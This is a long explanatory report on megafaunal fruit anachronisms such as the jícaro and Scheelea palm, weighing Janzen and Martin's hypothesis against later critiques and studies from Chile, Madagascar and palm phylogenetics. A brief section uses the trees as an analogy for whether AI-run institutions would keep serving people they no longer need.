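# Mutualistic traits that outlast the partner they served, in plants and in AI-run institutions

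## What it means for a mutualism to outlast its purpose

The jícaro (*Crescentia alata*) is a small tree of the dry lowlands between Mexico and Costa Rica. Bats pollinate its flowers, which grow straight out of the trunk, and its round green fruits have a shell so hard that people make bowls, ladles and rattles from it. Valverde-Rodríguez, Morales and García (2019), in *Germinación de semillas de Crescentia alata*, measured fruits from about 50 wild trees in Guanacaste, in north-western Costa Rica. The average fruit was just under 10 centimetres wide, weighed 415 grams and held 691 seeds. The dried seeds weighed only 29 grams, so most of the fruit is shell and sweet pulp.

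Few native animals can reach that pulp. Janzen and Martin (1982) reported in *Neotropical Anachronisms* that in Santa Rosa National Park, also in Guanacaste, the fruit falls while still green and takes a month or more to ripen on the ground, as its pulp turns from pale and slightly astringent to black, slimy and sweet. If no horse comes by, the fruit rots when the rains arrive, and the fermenting pulp kills the seeds. Shells occasionally crack on landing, but Janzen never found a seedling from a fruit that had cracked this way.

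A horse breaks the jícaro's shell between its front teeth, which takes a force of about 200 kilograms, then scoops out the pulp and swallows it with little chewing. One herd of 17 ate 666 fruits in a day. From the second day of such a diet, the dung is full of live seeds, and about 97 per cent of the filled seeds that Janzen washed out of it germinated. Seeds washed straight from the pulp did equally well, which suggests that the gut does nothing for the seed itself. The horse helps by breaking the shell and carrying the seeds away. Young jícaros were common where horses grazed, provided that the land did not burn every year, and extremely rare where horses had no access, even among dense stands of adult trees. This comparison of places did not include seedling counts, and horses may also help seedlings in other ways, such as by cropping the grass around them.

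A storage trial also suggests this. Valverde-Rodríguez and colleagues kept 25 whole fruits and a batch of cleaned seeds in the shade for 32 months. Afterwards, 4 per cent of the seeds left inside the fruits germinated, compared with 49 per cent of the cleaned seeds. The trial could not separate the effect of the pulp from that of the moisture, fungi and insects that come with rot. Because a greenhouse roof sheltered the fruits from rain, the result is evidence about whether the seeds die, but much weaker evidence about how quickly.

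Some rodents open jícaro fruits, mainly to eat the seeds. Flores-Alta, Rivera-Ortiz and Contreras González (2023), in *Seed removal by the squirrel Notocitellus adocetus*, watched a ground squirrel in western Mexico bore through the shell, pull out pulp and seeds, and eat the embryos at about 13 seeds a minute. In their plots, 39 per cent of the fruits had its marks. They class the squirrel as a seed predator, but note that it drops some seeds on the way to its burrow and that other animals might carry seeds from the fruits it leaves open.

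### Why a plant makes pulp

A mutualism is an interaction between two species in which each gains from the other. Seed dispersal by animals is among the most studied mutualisms between plants and animals, as Baños-Villalba, Blanco and colleagues (2017) note in *Seed dispersal by macaws shapes the landscape of an Amazonian ecosystem*. An animal that eats a fleshy fruit often swallows the seeds with the pulp and later drops them elsewhere in its dung, so the animal gets a meal and the plant's seeds are moved. Here, a disperser is an animal that carries seeds away from the parent plant and leaves them alive.

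Seeds benefit from being carried away because the ground under a parent tree is a bad place for them. Janzen and Martin describe *Scheelea rostrata*, a Costa Rican forest palm. As many as 5,000 fruits can pile up beneath one palm in a month. Agoutis (large ground-dwelling rodents), peccaries and other animals eat the first to fall and are soon full. The flesh rots off the rest, beetles lay eggs on nearly every exposed nut, and the larvae eat the seeds. Any seedling that survives has to grow in the shade of an adult of its own species, one of the strongest competitors it could meet.

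A tree that spreads its seeds through animals loses some of them to digestion, in addition to the sugar it puts into the fruit. Janzen (1981), in *Enterolobium Cyclocarpum Seed Passage Rate and Survival in Horses*, studied this loss in the guanacaste, a large tree of the pea family. Free-ranging horses swallowed about half the seeds in the fruits they ate, and six such horses passed at least 9 to 56 per cent of the swallowed seeds alive. At 56 per cent survival, the tree benefits only if a seed that lands alive in dung has a bit less than twice the chance of growing to maturity of a seed left under the tree. At 9 per cent, it needs about eleven times the chance, and the sugar used to make the pulp raises the required advantage further. Where almost all seeds under the parent die, even an elevenfold advantage is easy to reach.

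*Exaptation Traits for Megafaunal Mutualisms as a Factor in Plant Domestication* reverses this reasoning and treats the resources that go into the flesh as evidence that being eaten benefited the plants. It argues that because chewing and digestion kill so many seeds, plants would hardly have evolved sugary tissue and hard seed coats without such a benefit. That seems right for the period in which the flesh evolved, but it doesn't show whether the flesh still benefits the plants.

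### Anachronism, relaxed selection and decay

Many American plants have outlived the animals that ate them. In an article for the Arnold Arboretum, the science writer Connie Barlow dates the disappearance of the large mammals of the Americas to 13,000 years ago. Guimarães, Galetti and Jordano (2008), in *Seed Dispersal Anachronisms*, give 10,000 to 15,000 years ago for South America, and Janzen and Martin give roughly 10,000 for Central America. Central America lost more than 15 genera of large plant-eaters, including ground sloths, native horses and gomphotheres, which were relatives of the elephants.

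Such animals are usually called megafauna, but authors define the word differently. Janzen and Martin count mammals of more than 40 kilograms as large, while Guimarães and colleagues set the threshold at 1,000 kilograms. A horse of about 450 kilograms, the animal whose taste for jícaro is best documented, is megafauna under the first definition but not the second. A megafaunal fruit is a fleshy fruit whose size and structure suit it to being swallowed by very large animals.

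An evolutionary anachronism is a trait best explained by selection from a species that is now extinct. Nobody can watch that selection happen, so when Janzen and Martin called the jícaro's fruit an anachronism, they were proposing a hypothesis about its history. A fruit can be large, hard and mostly uneaten for other reasons.

Selection maintains traits against mutation. In every generation, mutation produces some trees with less pulp or blander pulp, and these trees leave fewer offspring as long as animals choose among fruits and carry the seeds of those they like. When the animals disappear, this selection weakens or stops, which biologists call relaxed selection. Trait decay, the later shrinking or loss of the trait, does not follow at once, and it need not follow at all if the trait has another use. A hard shell that once protected seeds from a gomphothere's molars may now keep out squirrels,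 in which case selection still maintains the shell even if it no longer maintains the pulp.

How quickly a trait decays depends a good deal on how much it burdens the organism. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, a work on animals that retain traces of behaviour they no longer need, distinguishes relaxed selection from reversed selection. Under relaxed selection, a trait is useless but does little harm, and it can persist for a very long time while neutral mutations slowly erode it. Under reversed selection, the trait has become harmful, individuals with less of it do better, and loss is more likely. The work's evidence includes insects and other arthropods that no longer reproduce sexually. Females in these species appear to have lost more of their sexual traits than males have. The proposed explanation is that maintaining these traits is likely to burden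 females, but neither helps nor harms the rare males.

Uneaten fruit pulp seems to be a burden on the plant, because it takes sugar to make and, in the jícaro, kills the seeds. One would expect selection to have acted against it, so its survival needs explaining. Janzen and Martin argued that too few generations have passed. They assumed that the trees live 100 to 500 years, so 10,000 years is only 20 to 100 consecutive lifetimes. Whether that is too few depends on how fast the trait decays, which population genetics can quantify.

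### Trait, benefit and species

The persistence of a trait, the persistence of its benefit, and the persistence of the species are three separate claims. Someone who sees a jícaro in fruit can easily confuse them and conclude that the old partnership has lasted.

In the parts of Santa Rosa without horses, the trait is intact, and jícaro trees still make hundreds of grams of shell and pulp per fruit. They get almost no benefit from it, because hardly any animals that carry seeds eat the fruit, and saplings are scarce. Where horses graze, the trees benefit again, although the horses are domestic stock whose wild relatives had been missing from the region for some 10,000 years. The horse is a substitute disperser, meaning an animal, person or physical process that now moves seeds once moved by an extinct animal. People who carry jícaro fruits home to make bowls are another. A benefit can therefore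 lapse for thousands of years and resume with a different partner, provided that the trait has not decayed.

The survival of the species is weak evidence for either of the other claims. An adult tree shows only that a seed once reached a good spot, possibly centuries ago. In Santa Rosa, the dense adult stands that now lack saplings may themselves have sprouted from horse dung, since horses had been in the region for some 400 years when Janzen and Martin wrote. They suppose that in the long gap before the Spanish brought horses, the jícaro survived as a rather rare tree, reduced to small patches in places such as marsh edges and floodplains, where it could do without its partner because it needed almost no dispersal to replace itself.

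Ecologists use the term extinction debt for species that are still alive but bound to die out because of a loss that has already happened. A long-lived tree can be in this state for centuries and still look healthy. *Gomortega keule*, a tree found only in Chile, is a possible case. Muñoz-Concha, Muñoz and Loayza (2020) report in *Anachronic Fruit Traits and Natural History Suggest Extinct Megafauna Herbivores as the Dispersers* that its fruit seems adapted for dispersal by large vertebrates, none of which live in its range today. The tree has kept this trait but is endangered. In principle, a plant could also lose the trait and do well, if its fruits shrank until small birds could swallow them.

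### A vanished partner and an idle one

In a mutualism where an animal gets a meal and a plant gets its seeds carried, one benefit can stop without the other. Both stop when the partner dies out. This report calls that case the vanished partner, and every evolutionary anachronism is by definition an example of it. An idle partner is still present and still takes the meal, but no longer gives anything in return.

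Many animals eat fruit without helping the plant. Janzen and Martin mention some that are "little more than fruit thieves", and others that carry seeds but leave them in places where the seeds die. Most of these animals were presumably never good dispersers, so they show how an unhelpful partner affects a plant but not how a good partner becomes unhelpful.

An idle partner is hard to tell from a working one because it still eats the fruit. Only a search for seedlings shows that none are growing. A vanished partner is easier to notice because the fruit rots on the ground, which is what first drew Janzen's attention.

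An extinct partner and an idle one also put a plant under different pressure. After an extinction, the plant still spends resources on making the pulp, but no animal is exploiting it. An idle partner can do further harm, because it may destroy seeds as it eats and may keep better partners away. Flores-Alta and colleagues saw squirrels frighten birds and reptiles, some from groups that disperse seeds, off the jícaro fruit. Selection against the trait could then be stronger than if the animal had died out. But an idle partner is still present and could resume its old role if conditions changed.

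### The question about AI-run institutions

People use these trees to ask about AI-run institutions, meaning firms, state bodies and other organisations in which AI systems do most of the work. Institutions today serve people and also need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and voters. If AI-run institutions stopped needing people, would they keep serving them out of institutional inertia (the tendency to keep doing something after the reason for it has gone), and for how long? In this comparison, the institution is the tree, its services are the fruit, and people are the horse. Unlike the horse, people would still be present and using the services, so mutualisms in which one partner stayed but stopped contributing fit the question better than the anachronistic fruits do. People would also care whether the services still reached them, which could stop even if the institution survived with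 all its procedures in place. The biology still comes first because it supplies the only measured decay times. Nobody has yet timed how long an AI-run institution goes on serving people it does not need.

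## The case that large fruits were shaped by extinct animals

Janzen and Martin opened their case with two scenes of *Scheelea rostrata*, a palm whose fallen fruit now rots in heaps beneath the parent. The first scene is set 12,000 years ago, late in the dry season, when other nutritious food is scarce. A herd of five gomphotheres comes to the grove every day and eats about 5,000 of the egg-sized yellow fruits. A bony wall around each nut protects the soft seeds from the animals' molars, so most nuts leave the gut whole. The animals drop them in small piles of dung along the trails between groves, on river banks, at forest edges and in gaps left by fallen trees.

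Most of these seeds die too. Agoutis pull nuts out of the dung and gnaw them open or bury them, and beetles lay eggs on the exposed nuts. The seedlings come mainly from nuts that lay deep in the dung or that a gomphothere dropped far from the seed-eaters gathered around the parent palms. Some palms grow up even where a seedling's chances are very low, because the herd keeps bringing seeds to the same sites.

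In the second picture, the gomphotheres are gone, and the palm's range begins to shrink within a century. After several thousand years, the palm grows in fewer habitats and at a lower density, in places so favourable that it can replace itself with hardly any dispersal.

Janzen and Martin made up the herd and its appetite as an illustration, and they had no fossil dung or old seedling counts to support them. Their story changes how a botanist interprets the living palm. Researchers had explained the thick nut wall as a defence against rodents and beetle larvae. They had attributed the wasted fruit to hunters killing the dispersers, or to the palm bearing more fruit than its dispersers could use. If gomphothere molars selected for the thick wall, rodents and beetles may have evolved ways through it later, and the wasted fruit is the share that gomphotheres used to eat.

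### Thirty-nine trees and eleven traits

In the lowland deciduous forest of Guanacaste, Janzen and Martin counted at least 39 species of trees and large shrubs that they considered reasonable candidates for a similar reconstruction. These species share most of the eleven traits that make up the "megafaunal dispersal syndrome". The fruit is large, stays closed when ripe, has pulp rich in sugar, oil or nitrogen, and looks, feels and tastes like fruits that large mammals eat in Africa. Its seeds are either tough enough to survive molars or, as in figs, small enough to escape them. The tree drops its fruit when ripe or well before, and bats, birds and monkeys take much less of it than the tree bears. Different species ripen at different times of year. Much of the crop rots, and the native animals that eat the rest destroy many of the seeds. Introduced horses, pigs or cattle eat the fruit eagerly.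 The trees grow on flat or gently sloping ground where large animals would have walked.

For this last trait, Janzen and Martin offered a comparison from southern Sonora, in north-western Mexico. An earlier botanist had listed 32 prominent woody species on steep, rocky slopes there, and none had fruits or seeds suited to transport by large mammals. On the adjacent floodplains and stream beds, Janzen and Martin could name eight species with such fruits or seeds. The pattern fits their hypothesis, but valley floors also have deeper soil and more water than rocky slopes, and either could favour large fruits without help from animals.

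They also saw signs of the same missing animals in spines. *Acrocomia* palms have spines 7 to 11 centimetres long on the undersides of their leaf stalks, where they do nothing to stop a rodent from climbing the trunk to the fruit. On very spiny trees of the American dry forest, the spines are usually best developed within 4 to 6 metres of the ground, as they are on African trees that large browsers feed on. This evidence supports the case because leaves and fruits face different pressures, so an explanation that fits both is less likely to result from how the fruits were selected.

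### Livestock and elephants as stand-ins

Gomphotheres are extinct, so Janzen and Martin looked at how large living mammals treat the fruit. Where free-ranging horses, cattle and pigs are numerous, they normally eat all the fallen fruit of most of the candidate trees. Horses and cattle readily eat the fruits of four common trees, the jícaro, guanacaste, guácimo and cenízaro. Janzen and Martin regarded the arrival of Spanish livestock as an experiment that had been running for 400 years, and thought that some tree populations might already look more like those of the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch when the megafauna lived, than like those of 1500.

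A living animal's appetite for a fruit is limited evidence that extinct animals shaped it, though. Cattle come from the Old World and had no part in the evolution of any American fruit, yet they eat guanacaste pods as readily as horses do. Their behaviour shows that a large mammal will eat the fruit and can move the seeds, but not that the fruit evolved because of large mammals.

Kibale forest in Uganda offered a better comparison, because elephants had disappeared from one part of it but were still numerous in another. Elephants there swallow the fruits of *Balanites wilsoniana*, which are 10 to 15 centimetres long and weigh 100 to 150 grams. In the part without elephants, Janzen found many of these fruits rotting under the trees. Where elephants remained, they had eaten every fallen fruit, and seeds were germinating in their dung along the trails. The tree species and the forest were the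 same in both places, so the missing elephants are the obvious explanation for the rotting fruit.

Janzen and Martin took seriously a rival explanation, that tropical trees are only loosely adapted to their dispersers and routinely waste much of their fruit. Janzen's observations in Uganda and Cameroon suggested that such waste is rare where the full set of animals survives, but they came from field visits, and he gave no counts of trees or fruits.

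Janzen and Martin also proposed a wider test. New Guinea and tropical Australia never had mammals that would have selected for megafaunal fruits, but Africa and Asia still have them. If the hypothesis is right, the fruits of tropical America should resemble those of Africa and Asia more than those of New Guinea and Australia. This test is stronger than any observation of livestock because the hypothesis could fail it.

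### Why the fruits would still be there

The hypothesis requires that the fruits have outlasted the animals that ate them by some 10,000 years. Janzen and Martin argued that this was too few tree generations for all the surviving species to have reached a new evolutionary equilibrium with the remaining animals. Guimarães and colleagues later estimated that it was 100 to 200 generations for some tropical species.

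Janzen and Martin expected tree populations to adjust in two ways, at different speeds. The number of trees and where they grow can change within a few generations, simply because seeds stop arriving. The fruit changes only as trees with different genes leave more offspring. Janzen and Martin accepted that most tree populations had finished the first adjustment, but doubted that evolution had finished the second. They offered no rate of change to support this, so the claim is a judgement of plausibility, and it leaves open how much the fruits may already have changed.

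Janzen and Martin studied only trees that survived, partly because they knew of no large fossil flora of extinct megafaunal trees in the region. The trees most dependent on gomphotheres may have died out long ago, leaving only those that could manage without the animals. The survivors would then be a poor sample for judging how close the old partnerships were.

### A definition taken from elephants

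Janzen and Martin used some of the eleven traits, such as fruit that rots uneaten and appeals to cattle, to choose the trees, so those traits cannot also confirm their explanation. Their list had no measurements either; a fruit had to be large, but they set no minimum size. The ecologist Henry Howe published a critique in 1985, and Guimarães and colleagues later called the original definition too vague because it included many fruits that have reliable dispersers today.

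Guimarães and colleagues based their definition on an earlier study of the fruits that African forest elephants disperse, so that it would not depend on the behaviour of American animals. It has two types. Type I is a fleshy fruit 4 to 10 centimetres in diameter with up to five large seeds, generally more than 2 centimetres across. Type II is a fleshy fruit more than 10 centimetres in diameter with more than 100 small seeds. Large fruits without soft pulp do not qualify, so the very large fruits of some palms and relatives of the Brazil nut count as nut-like fruits that rodents disperse.

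These criteria avoid circular reasoning because applying them only requires measuring fruits and counting seeds, and the limits come from what elephants eat on another continent. A researcher can classify American fruits before asking whether living animals disperse them badly. Living animals may turn out to disperse them well, and for many species they partly do. Guimarães and colleagues accept that tapirs, monkeys, rodents and even bats still move some of the seeds, and claim only that the plants lost their largest dispersers.

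Any fixed limit is also somewhat arbitrary. The jícaro fruits measured in Guanacaste averaged just under 10 centimetres across and held nearly 700 seeds, so the average jícaro is slightly too small for type II, although many individual fruits would qualify.

Guimarães and colleagues had data on 1,361 species, of which 103 met one of the two definitions. These belong to about 20 plant families, many of them unrelated, which suggests that such fruits evolved many times. Their frequency varies by habitat. They made up 30 per cent of 147 species at a site in the Pantanal, a seasonal wetland in Brazil, and 13 per cent of 246 fleshy-fruited tree species at a site in the Atlantic rainforest. The full sample was not a systematic survey of any flora, and the researchers advise caution about its percentages.

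If most megafaunal fruits came from a few families in which all fruits are large, a comparison across all plants would reflect shared ancestry more than dispersal. Guimarães and colleagues therefore compared megafaunal species with other members of their own families. The megafaunal fruits were longer and wider in all 13 families with size data and heavier in all 10 with weight data. They held more seeds in 11 of 13 families, and their individual seeds were heavier in all 9 families with data.

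The results for length and width were almost inevitable, since the definition of a megafaunal fruit excluded any less than 4 centimetres across. Colour is more informative because it was not part of the definition. About 94 per cent of the megafaunal fruits with colour data were green, brown or yellow. In the other communities that Guimarães and colleagues examined, from Peru to Europe, fruits are mostly black, purple or red, the colours typical of fruits that birds eat. This difference is what one would expect if the group, defined by size and seed number, is real.

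They also suggested how a plant would benefit from such a fruit. Living American fruit-eaters seem unable to disperse seeds more than about 3.5 to 4 centimetres across, with tapirs as the main exception. Bigger seeds produce stronger seedlings but are usually dispersed less well. An animal weighing several tonnes removes this conflict, because it can swallow many large seeds and carry them for kilometres. However, large seeds also help seedlings in flooded places and on poor soils, where many of these plants grow, and Guimarães and colleagues could not rule out that such conditions influenced seed size as well.

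In most of the genera they compared, the megafaunal species have larger fruits than their close relatives. *Attalea*, the palm genus in which botanists now usually place *Scheelea*, is an exception, because some of its megafaunal species have fruits no larger than those of relatives that rodents disperse. Janzen and Martin therefore introduced their idea with a palm from a group in which fruit size is a poor guide to the disperser.

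### What the gomphotheres of Chile ate

For more than 40 years, researchers mostly inferred what the extinct animals ate. Janzen and Martin assumed that gomphotheres and ground sloths ate wild fruit because living large herbivores do. In *Fossil evidence of proboscidean frugivory and its lasting impact*, González-Guarda, Loayza and colleagues (2025) looked for direct traces of diet in the teeth of *Notiomastodon platensis*. This animal was a gomphothere, though press accounts call it a mastodon. One estimate puts its body mass at 6,000 kilograms, which makes it megafauna under any definition.

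The supporting file for González Guarda's *Robust fossil evidence for Proboscidean frugivory and its lasting impact*, an earlier version of the work, describes 96 molars from 40 sites in Chile, about 30,000 to 12,000 years old. The team combined three methods, each covering a different stretch of an animal's life, but did not apply all three to every tooth.

Carbon isotopes in the enamel reflect the kind of plants an animal ate while the tooth was forming. Trees and shrubs leave a different isotope ratio from the grasses of warm, open country. Plants with the tree-and-shrub ratio made up an average of 93 per cent of the diet in the northern part of the range and practically all of it in the south. This places the animals in or near woodland, where fruit would have been available, but the isotopes don't show whether they ate it.

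Microscopic wear on a tooth's chewing surface reflects what the animal ate in the last days or weeks before death. Of 19 *Notiomastodon* teeth, 89 per cent had small punctures that specialists associate with hard items such as seeds. The figure was 33 per cent for six African forest elephants and close to zero for savanna and Asian elephants.

The most direct evidence comes from dental calculus, hardened plaque that traps food particles over an animal's life. Of the 27 samples listed with plant remains, 23 contained reserve starch, which plants store in seeds and roots as well as fruits. The amounts ranged from fewer than 150 grains per gram of calculus to nearly a million, with the highest values at the ancient lake of Tagua Tagua in central Chile. *The disappearance of mastodons still threatens the native forests of South America*, from Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, reports that the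 team found starch and plant tissue typical of fleshy fruits such as those of the Chilean palm (*Jubaea chilensis*).

It is less clear how often the animals ate fruit. According to the university's release, they ate it frequently, while Luntz (2025), in *South American Forests Are Still Missing Their Mastodons 10,000 Years Later*, calls the animal an occasional fruit-eater that lived mostly on leaves. The supporting file is closer to Luntz on the leaves. Based on plant remains in the calculus, it classifies 42 of 44 molars as those of browsers, animals that feed on trees and shrubs.

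González Guarda also considered whether the palm remains might reflect isolated events. The palm does not grow today where the teeth were found, and earlier work had described ice-age central Chile as too cold and wet for it. But he cited oxygen isotopes suggesting warmer conditions for some of the animals, and microscopic palm remains in the sediments of Tagua Tagua. These findings make it likely that palms grew nearby, but do not show how much of the animals' diet was palm fruit.

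### From eating to shaping

The university's release presents the Chilean teeth as proof of the 1982 hypothesis, but the published abstract claims only evidence that *Notiomastodon* ate fruit. For the animal to have shaped the fruit, enough seeds must also have survived its gut, trees with larger or sweeter fruits must have left more offspring because of the animal, and this must have gone on long enough to change the species.

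Janzen and Martin made the distinction when they discussed the agouti. They wrote that agoutis might start to disperse a tree's seeds fairly well after the megafauna disappeared, without any evolution in either species. The same reasoning applies to gomphotheres, which reached South America only about three million years ago, when a land bridge joined it to the north. A South American fruit that was already large by then must owe its size to something else, perhaps to ground sloths, which had lived on the continent far longer. Identifying the animals that shaped a particular tree's fruit therefore depends on knowing when the fruit became large, and teeth from the last 30,000 years cannot show that.

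González-Guarda and colleagues used a machine-learning model to compare the conservation status of plants with megafaunal fruits in different parts of South America. In central Chile, 40 per cent of these species are now threatened. Rivals, a co-author of the study, attributes this in *When lost giants were the architects of Neotropical forests* (2025) to the lack of medium-sized mammals there that could replace the gomphotheres. In tropical regions, where tapirs and monkeys still carry seeds, Rivals puts the share at about a quarter of central Chile's, and Luntz puts it at 4 to 10 per cent.

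The contrast is large and in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But central Chile also differs from the tropics in its dry-summer climate and long history of farming, either of which could endanger a tree that still had its dispersers. The 40 per cent figure would be more informative if compared with the share of small-fruited plants that are threatened in the same region, because climate and farming would affect those too. Even a clear difference would show only that large-fruited plants need large dispersers now, and their fruit could still have evolved for other reasons.

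Madagascar offers more direct evidence on whether plant traits are linked to extinct animals. About 1,000 years ago, the island lost every animal heavier than 10 kilograms, including elephant birds, giant lemurs and giant tortoises. *Legacy of the Lost and Pressure of the Present* (Pu, Zizka and Onstein, 2025) covers 2,852 plant species whose seeds travel through animal guts. The widest seed that any living Malagasy fruit-eater is known to disperse is 24.6 millimetres wide. Fifteen species have wider seeds, up to 67.5 millimetres in the palm *Borassus madagascariensis*.

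Pu and colleagues divided the island into squares of 30 by 30 kilometres and kept the 361 that had enough species. For each square they compared the upper end of seed widths with the body mass of the largest fruit-eaters, living and extinct, while allowing for climate and human pressure. In the 66 squares where at least one of the fifteen species grows, seeds were larger where the extinct animals had been heavier, and the size of living animals made no detectable difference. In the other 295 squares, seeds were larger where the living animals were heavier, and the size of extinct animals made no detectable difference.

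This switch is the most interesting result in the study, because a general tendency for large things to occur together would not easily produce it. Several features of the method weaken the result. The model accounts for only about 24 per cent of the variation in seed width in the 66 squares, and it fitted these areas poorly when Pu and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger squares. They reconstructed the ranges of the extinct animals from patchy fossils, and assumed that plants and animals in the same square interacted. They also measured the upper end of seed size at the 95th percentile, to keep outliers from dominating. A single giant-seeded species among a hundred others lies above that cut and barely affects the figure, so the result may partly describe other large-seeded plants in the same squares.

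Seeds could have come to match extinct animals in two ways. Selection by elephant birds and giant lemurs may have enlarged the seeds. Alternatively, plants that already had large seeds may have spread and survived only where some animal could swallow them. A map of where species grow today would look much the same in either case. Telling the two apart would require a dated family tree showing whether the plants' seeds grew larger after the animals arrived.

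## The case that living animals and other causes explain the fruits

Henry Howe's 1985 critique, *Gomphothere Fruits*, raised three main objections to Janzen and Martin's hypothesis: their definition of a megafaunal fruit was too loose, many of the trees they listed still had living dispersers, and their tests were weak. Doughty (2015) still described a strong debate over how far the large-seeded trees of tropical America had evolved together with extinct fruit-eaters. Not all critics rejected the idea outright. Guimarães and colleagues quote one who wrote that its assumptions "need rethinking" but expected "an edifying refinement" to come out of the dispute.

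### Criteria that stayed loose in use

Guimarães and colleagues answered the complaint about the definition by setting size limits based on elephants, but their data show that they did not apply these limits strictly. Large-seeded fruits should be at least 4 centimetres across with up to five seeds, yet the 24 legume species on their list average 2.9 centimetres in diameter and 11 seeds per fruit, and the 22 palms average 3.7 centimetres in diameter. They seem to have let long, narrow fruits qualify by length. That choice is defensible, since elephants may well like long pods, but these two families supply 46 of the 103 megafaunal species, and applying the limits strictly would shorten the list considerably.

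Other botanists have not always used the limits. When Muñoz-Concha and colleagues described the fruit of the Chilean tree *Gomortega keule* as over-sized, a referee asked what they were comparing it with, and why they had not used the exact range that Guimarães and colleagues had published twelve years earlier.

### Animals that carry the seeds today

The objection that living animals disperse these fruits has held up better. Guimarães and colleagues report extremely limited dispersal in the field for only a few species with megafaunal fruits, such as *Hymenaea courbaril*, a tropical American legume tree. This is a substantial concession, because the apparent lack of living dispersers was a large part of the case for extinct ones.

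For *Multiple External Seed Dispersers Challenge the Megafaunal Syndrome Anachronism* (2019), Blanco, Tella and colleagues watched six palm species with megafaunal fruits in Bolivia and Brazil, partly with camera traps. Four of the six belong to *Attalea*, the genus of the palm that Janzen and Martin used to introduce their idea. Rodents, monkeys, members of the dog family and many kinds of birds carried the seeds, with parrots doing most of the long-distance carrying.

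Parrots can move seeds that are too large for them to swallow, unlike animals that carry seeds in the gut. A parrot can fly off with a fruit in its beak or feet, eat the flesh on a perch and drop the stone. If parrots have long moved these palms' seeds this way, the size of the fruit does not prove that a giant animal once ate it.

A parrot's taste for a palm fruit, like a cow's taste for a guanacaste pod, does not show which animal made the fruit large. To explain the fruit's size, a sceptic would have to show that parrots prefer larger or fleshier fruits, or disperse their seeds better. Guimarães and colleagues also cite Barlow's grading of anachronisms as moderate, substantial or extreme. A graded claim is more plausible than a claim of total dependence, but it is harder to refute, since a researcher can move a tree with many living dispersers down to "moderate" instead of taking it off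 the list.

### Feeding trials and a poisonous pod

Since 1985, researchers have run some tests that the hypothesis could fail. In *A Test of Potential Pleistocene Mammal Seed Dispersal in Anachronistic Fruits*, Boone, Davis and colleagues (2015) offered three supposedly anachronistic North American fruits to Asian elephants and domestic horses. American persimmon seeds germinated more often and sooner after passing through an elephant, but Osage orange seeds did not benefit. Neither kind of seed survived a horse's gut, and both animals refused to eat pawpaws. Boone and colleagues concluded that extinct relatives of the elephant could have been important dispersers of the persimmon, but probably not of the other two.

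That is one success among three well-known candidates. The Osage orange result is less damaging than it looks, because a seed can benefit from being carried even if passing through the gut doesn't help it, as jícaro seeds do with horses. The refusal of pawpaws is harder to discount, although a captive animal may turn down a fruit because it is unfamiliar.

The Kentucky coffeetree (*Gymnocladus dioicus*), a rare wild tree of eastern and central North America, shows another weakness in the megafaunal hypothesis. Its pods look like fruits that elephants and rhinoceroses eat, but their pulp and seeds are poisonous to cattle and sheep, and the only confirmed disperser is water. *The anomalous Kentucky coffeetree* (2009) concludes from these and other features of the tree's life that it is probably an anachronism. Janzen and Martin had treated the appetite of livestock as a sign of a megafaunal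 fruit. If a pod that poisons livestock can also be a megafaunal fruit, the behaviour of livestock cannot count against the hypothesis, so it should not count for much in its favour either. Mastodons may have tolerated poisons that cattle cannot, but they are extinct, so no feeding trial can test this.

Gomphothere teeth from Chile have answered the old objection that nobody knew whether these animals ate fruit. The present state of Chile's trees is weaker evidence for extinct dispersers, because people also affect the trees. Nautilus' *How Ancient Beasts Spread Sweet Fruits* points out that people harvest the fruit of the Chilean palm, which leaves fewer seeds for any animal to carry. The referee who queried the size of *Gomortega* fruit also objected that all the experimental evidence went against the idea that the tree's seeds disperse best through an animal's gut. This was a reviewer's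 opinion, but the case that *Gomortega* had extinct dispersers rests heavily on what its fruit looks like.

### Palms in a world without giants

Plants once went without giant animals for far longer than they now have in the Americas. When the dinosaurs other than birds died out 66 million years ago, the surviving mammals were about the size of rats. Plant-eaters weighing more than 1,000 kilograms did not reappear until about 40 million years ago. If large fruits depend on giant animals to disperse their seeds, plants should have evolved such fruits less often during this gap.

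Onstein, Kissling and Linder (2022), in *The megaherbivore gap after the non-avian dinosaur extinctions modified trait evolution*, tested this prediction on palms. They combined a family tree of all 2,539 living species with fruit lengths for about 2,050 of them, and counted any fruit at least 4 centimetres long as megafaunal. They used a statistical model to estimate how often palm lineages had switched from small fruits to large ones and back, allowing the rates to differ between the age of the dinosaurs, the gap, and the 40 million years since. Switches to large fruits were more frequent during the gap than before or after it. Switches back to small fruits were rare throughout, and slightly rarer in the gap.

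Onstein and colleagues think that the palms had other partners during the roughly 25 million years without giants. Fruit-eating birds and small to medium-sized tree-dwelling mammals were diversifying at the time, and probably dispersed palm fruits well. The climate was also warm, and rainforest was spreading. The result is therefore evidence that palms can evolve 4-centimetre fruits without giants, but it doesn't show how long a lineage keeps such fruits when no animal disperses its seeds.

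Four centimetres is also a fairly low threshold, since parrots and rodents disperse palm fruits of about that size today. The result may not hold for fruits three times as long, such as those of some *Borassus* palms. The family tree also includes only living species. If the palms that relied most on dinosaurs died out during the gap, the model would miss them and underestimate the risk of having large fruits. Onstein and colleagues raise this possibility. They also kept three large-fruited species that animals do not normally disperse, including the coconut, because leaving them out would have distorted the history of the family.

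The same study covered spines, which Janzen and Martin had interpreted as another sign of extinct animals. Palms evolved spines more slowly during the gap, as expected if there were no giant browsers, but they lost them at an unchanged rate. When Onstein and colleagues looked only at stem spines, they found that both gains and losses had sped up. Some palms also use spines to climb, so defense against browsers is not their only use. The evidence on spines is too mixed to show a general decline, but it fits the absence of giants better than the evidence on fruit does.

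### Fruit size and today's mammals

If extinct giants explain today's fruits, fruit size in a region should match its extinct animals better than its living ones. *Frugivore-fruit size relationships between palms and mammals* (Lim, Svenning and colleagues, 2020) tests this in 129 regions of the tropics, most of them countries or parts of large countries. For each region, it compares the upper end of palm fruit length with the upper end of body mass among fruit-eating mammals, first using only the mammals alive today and then adding back every species lost in the last 130,000 years or so. The upper end of body mass averages about 52 kilograms per region today and would average about 602 kilograms without the extinctions.

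Today's mammals and climate together accounted for 53 per cent of the worldwide variation in fruit size, compared with 35 per cent when extinct mammals were included.

Tropical America, where Janzen and Martin made their case, is the exception. Mammals there accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation, whether or not extinct species were included. When Lim and colleagues allowed for the tendency of neighbouring regions to resemble each other, the figure stayed at 29 per cent with the extinct species and fell to 24 per cent without them. The advantage of including extinct species is small and did not hold under the strictest assumptions about which of them ate fruit.

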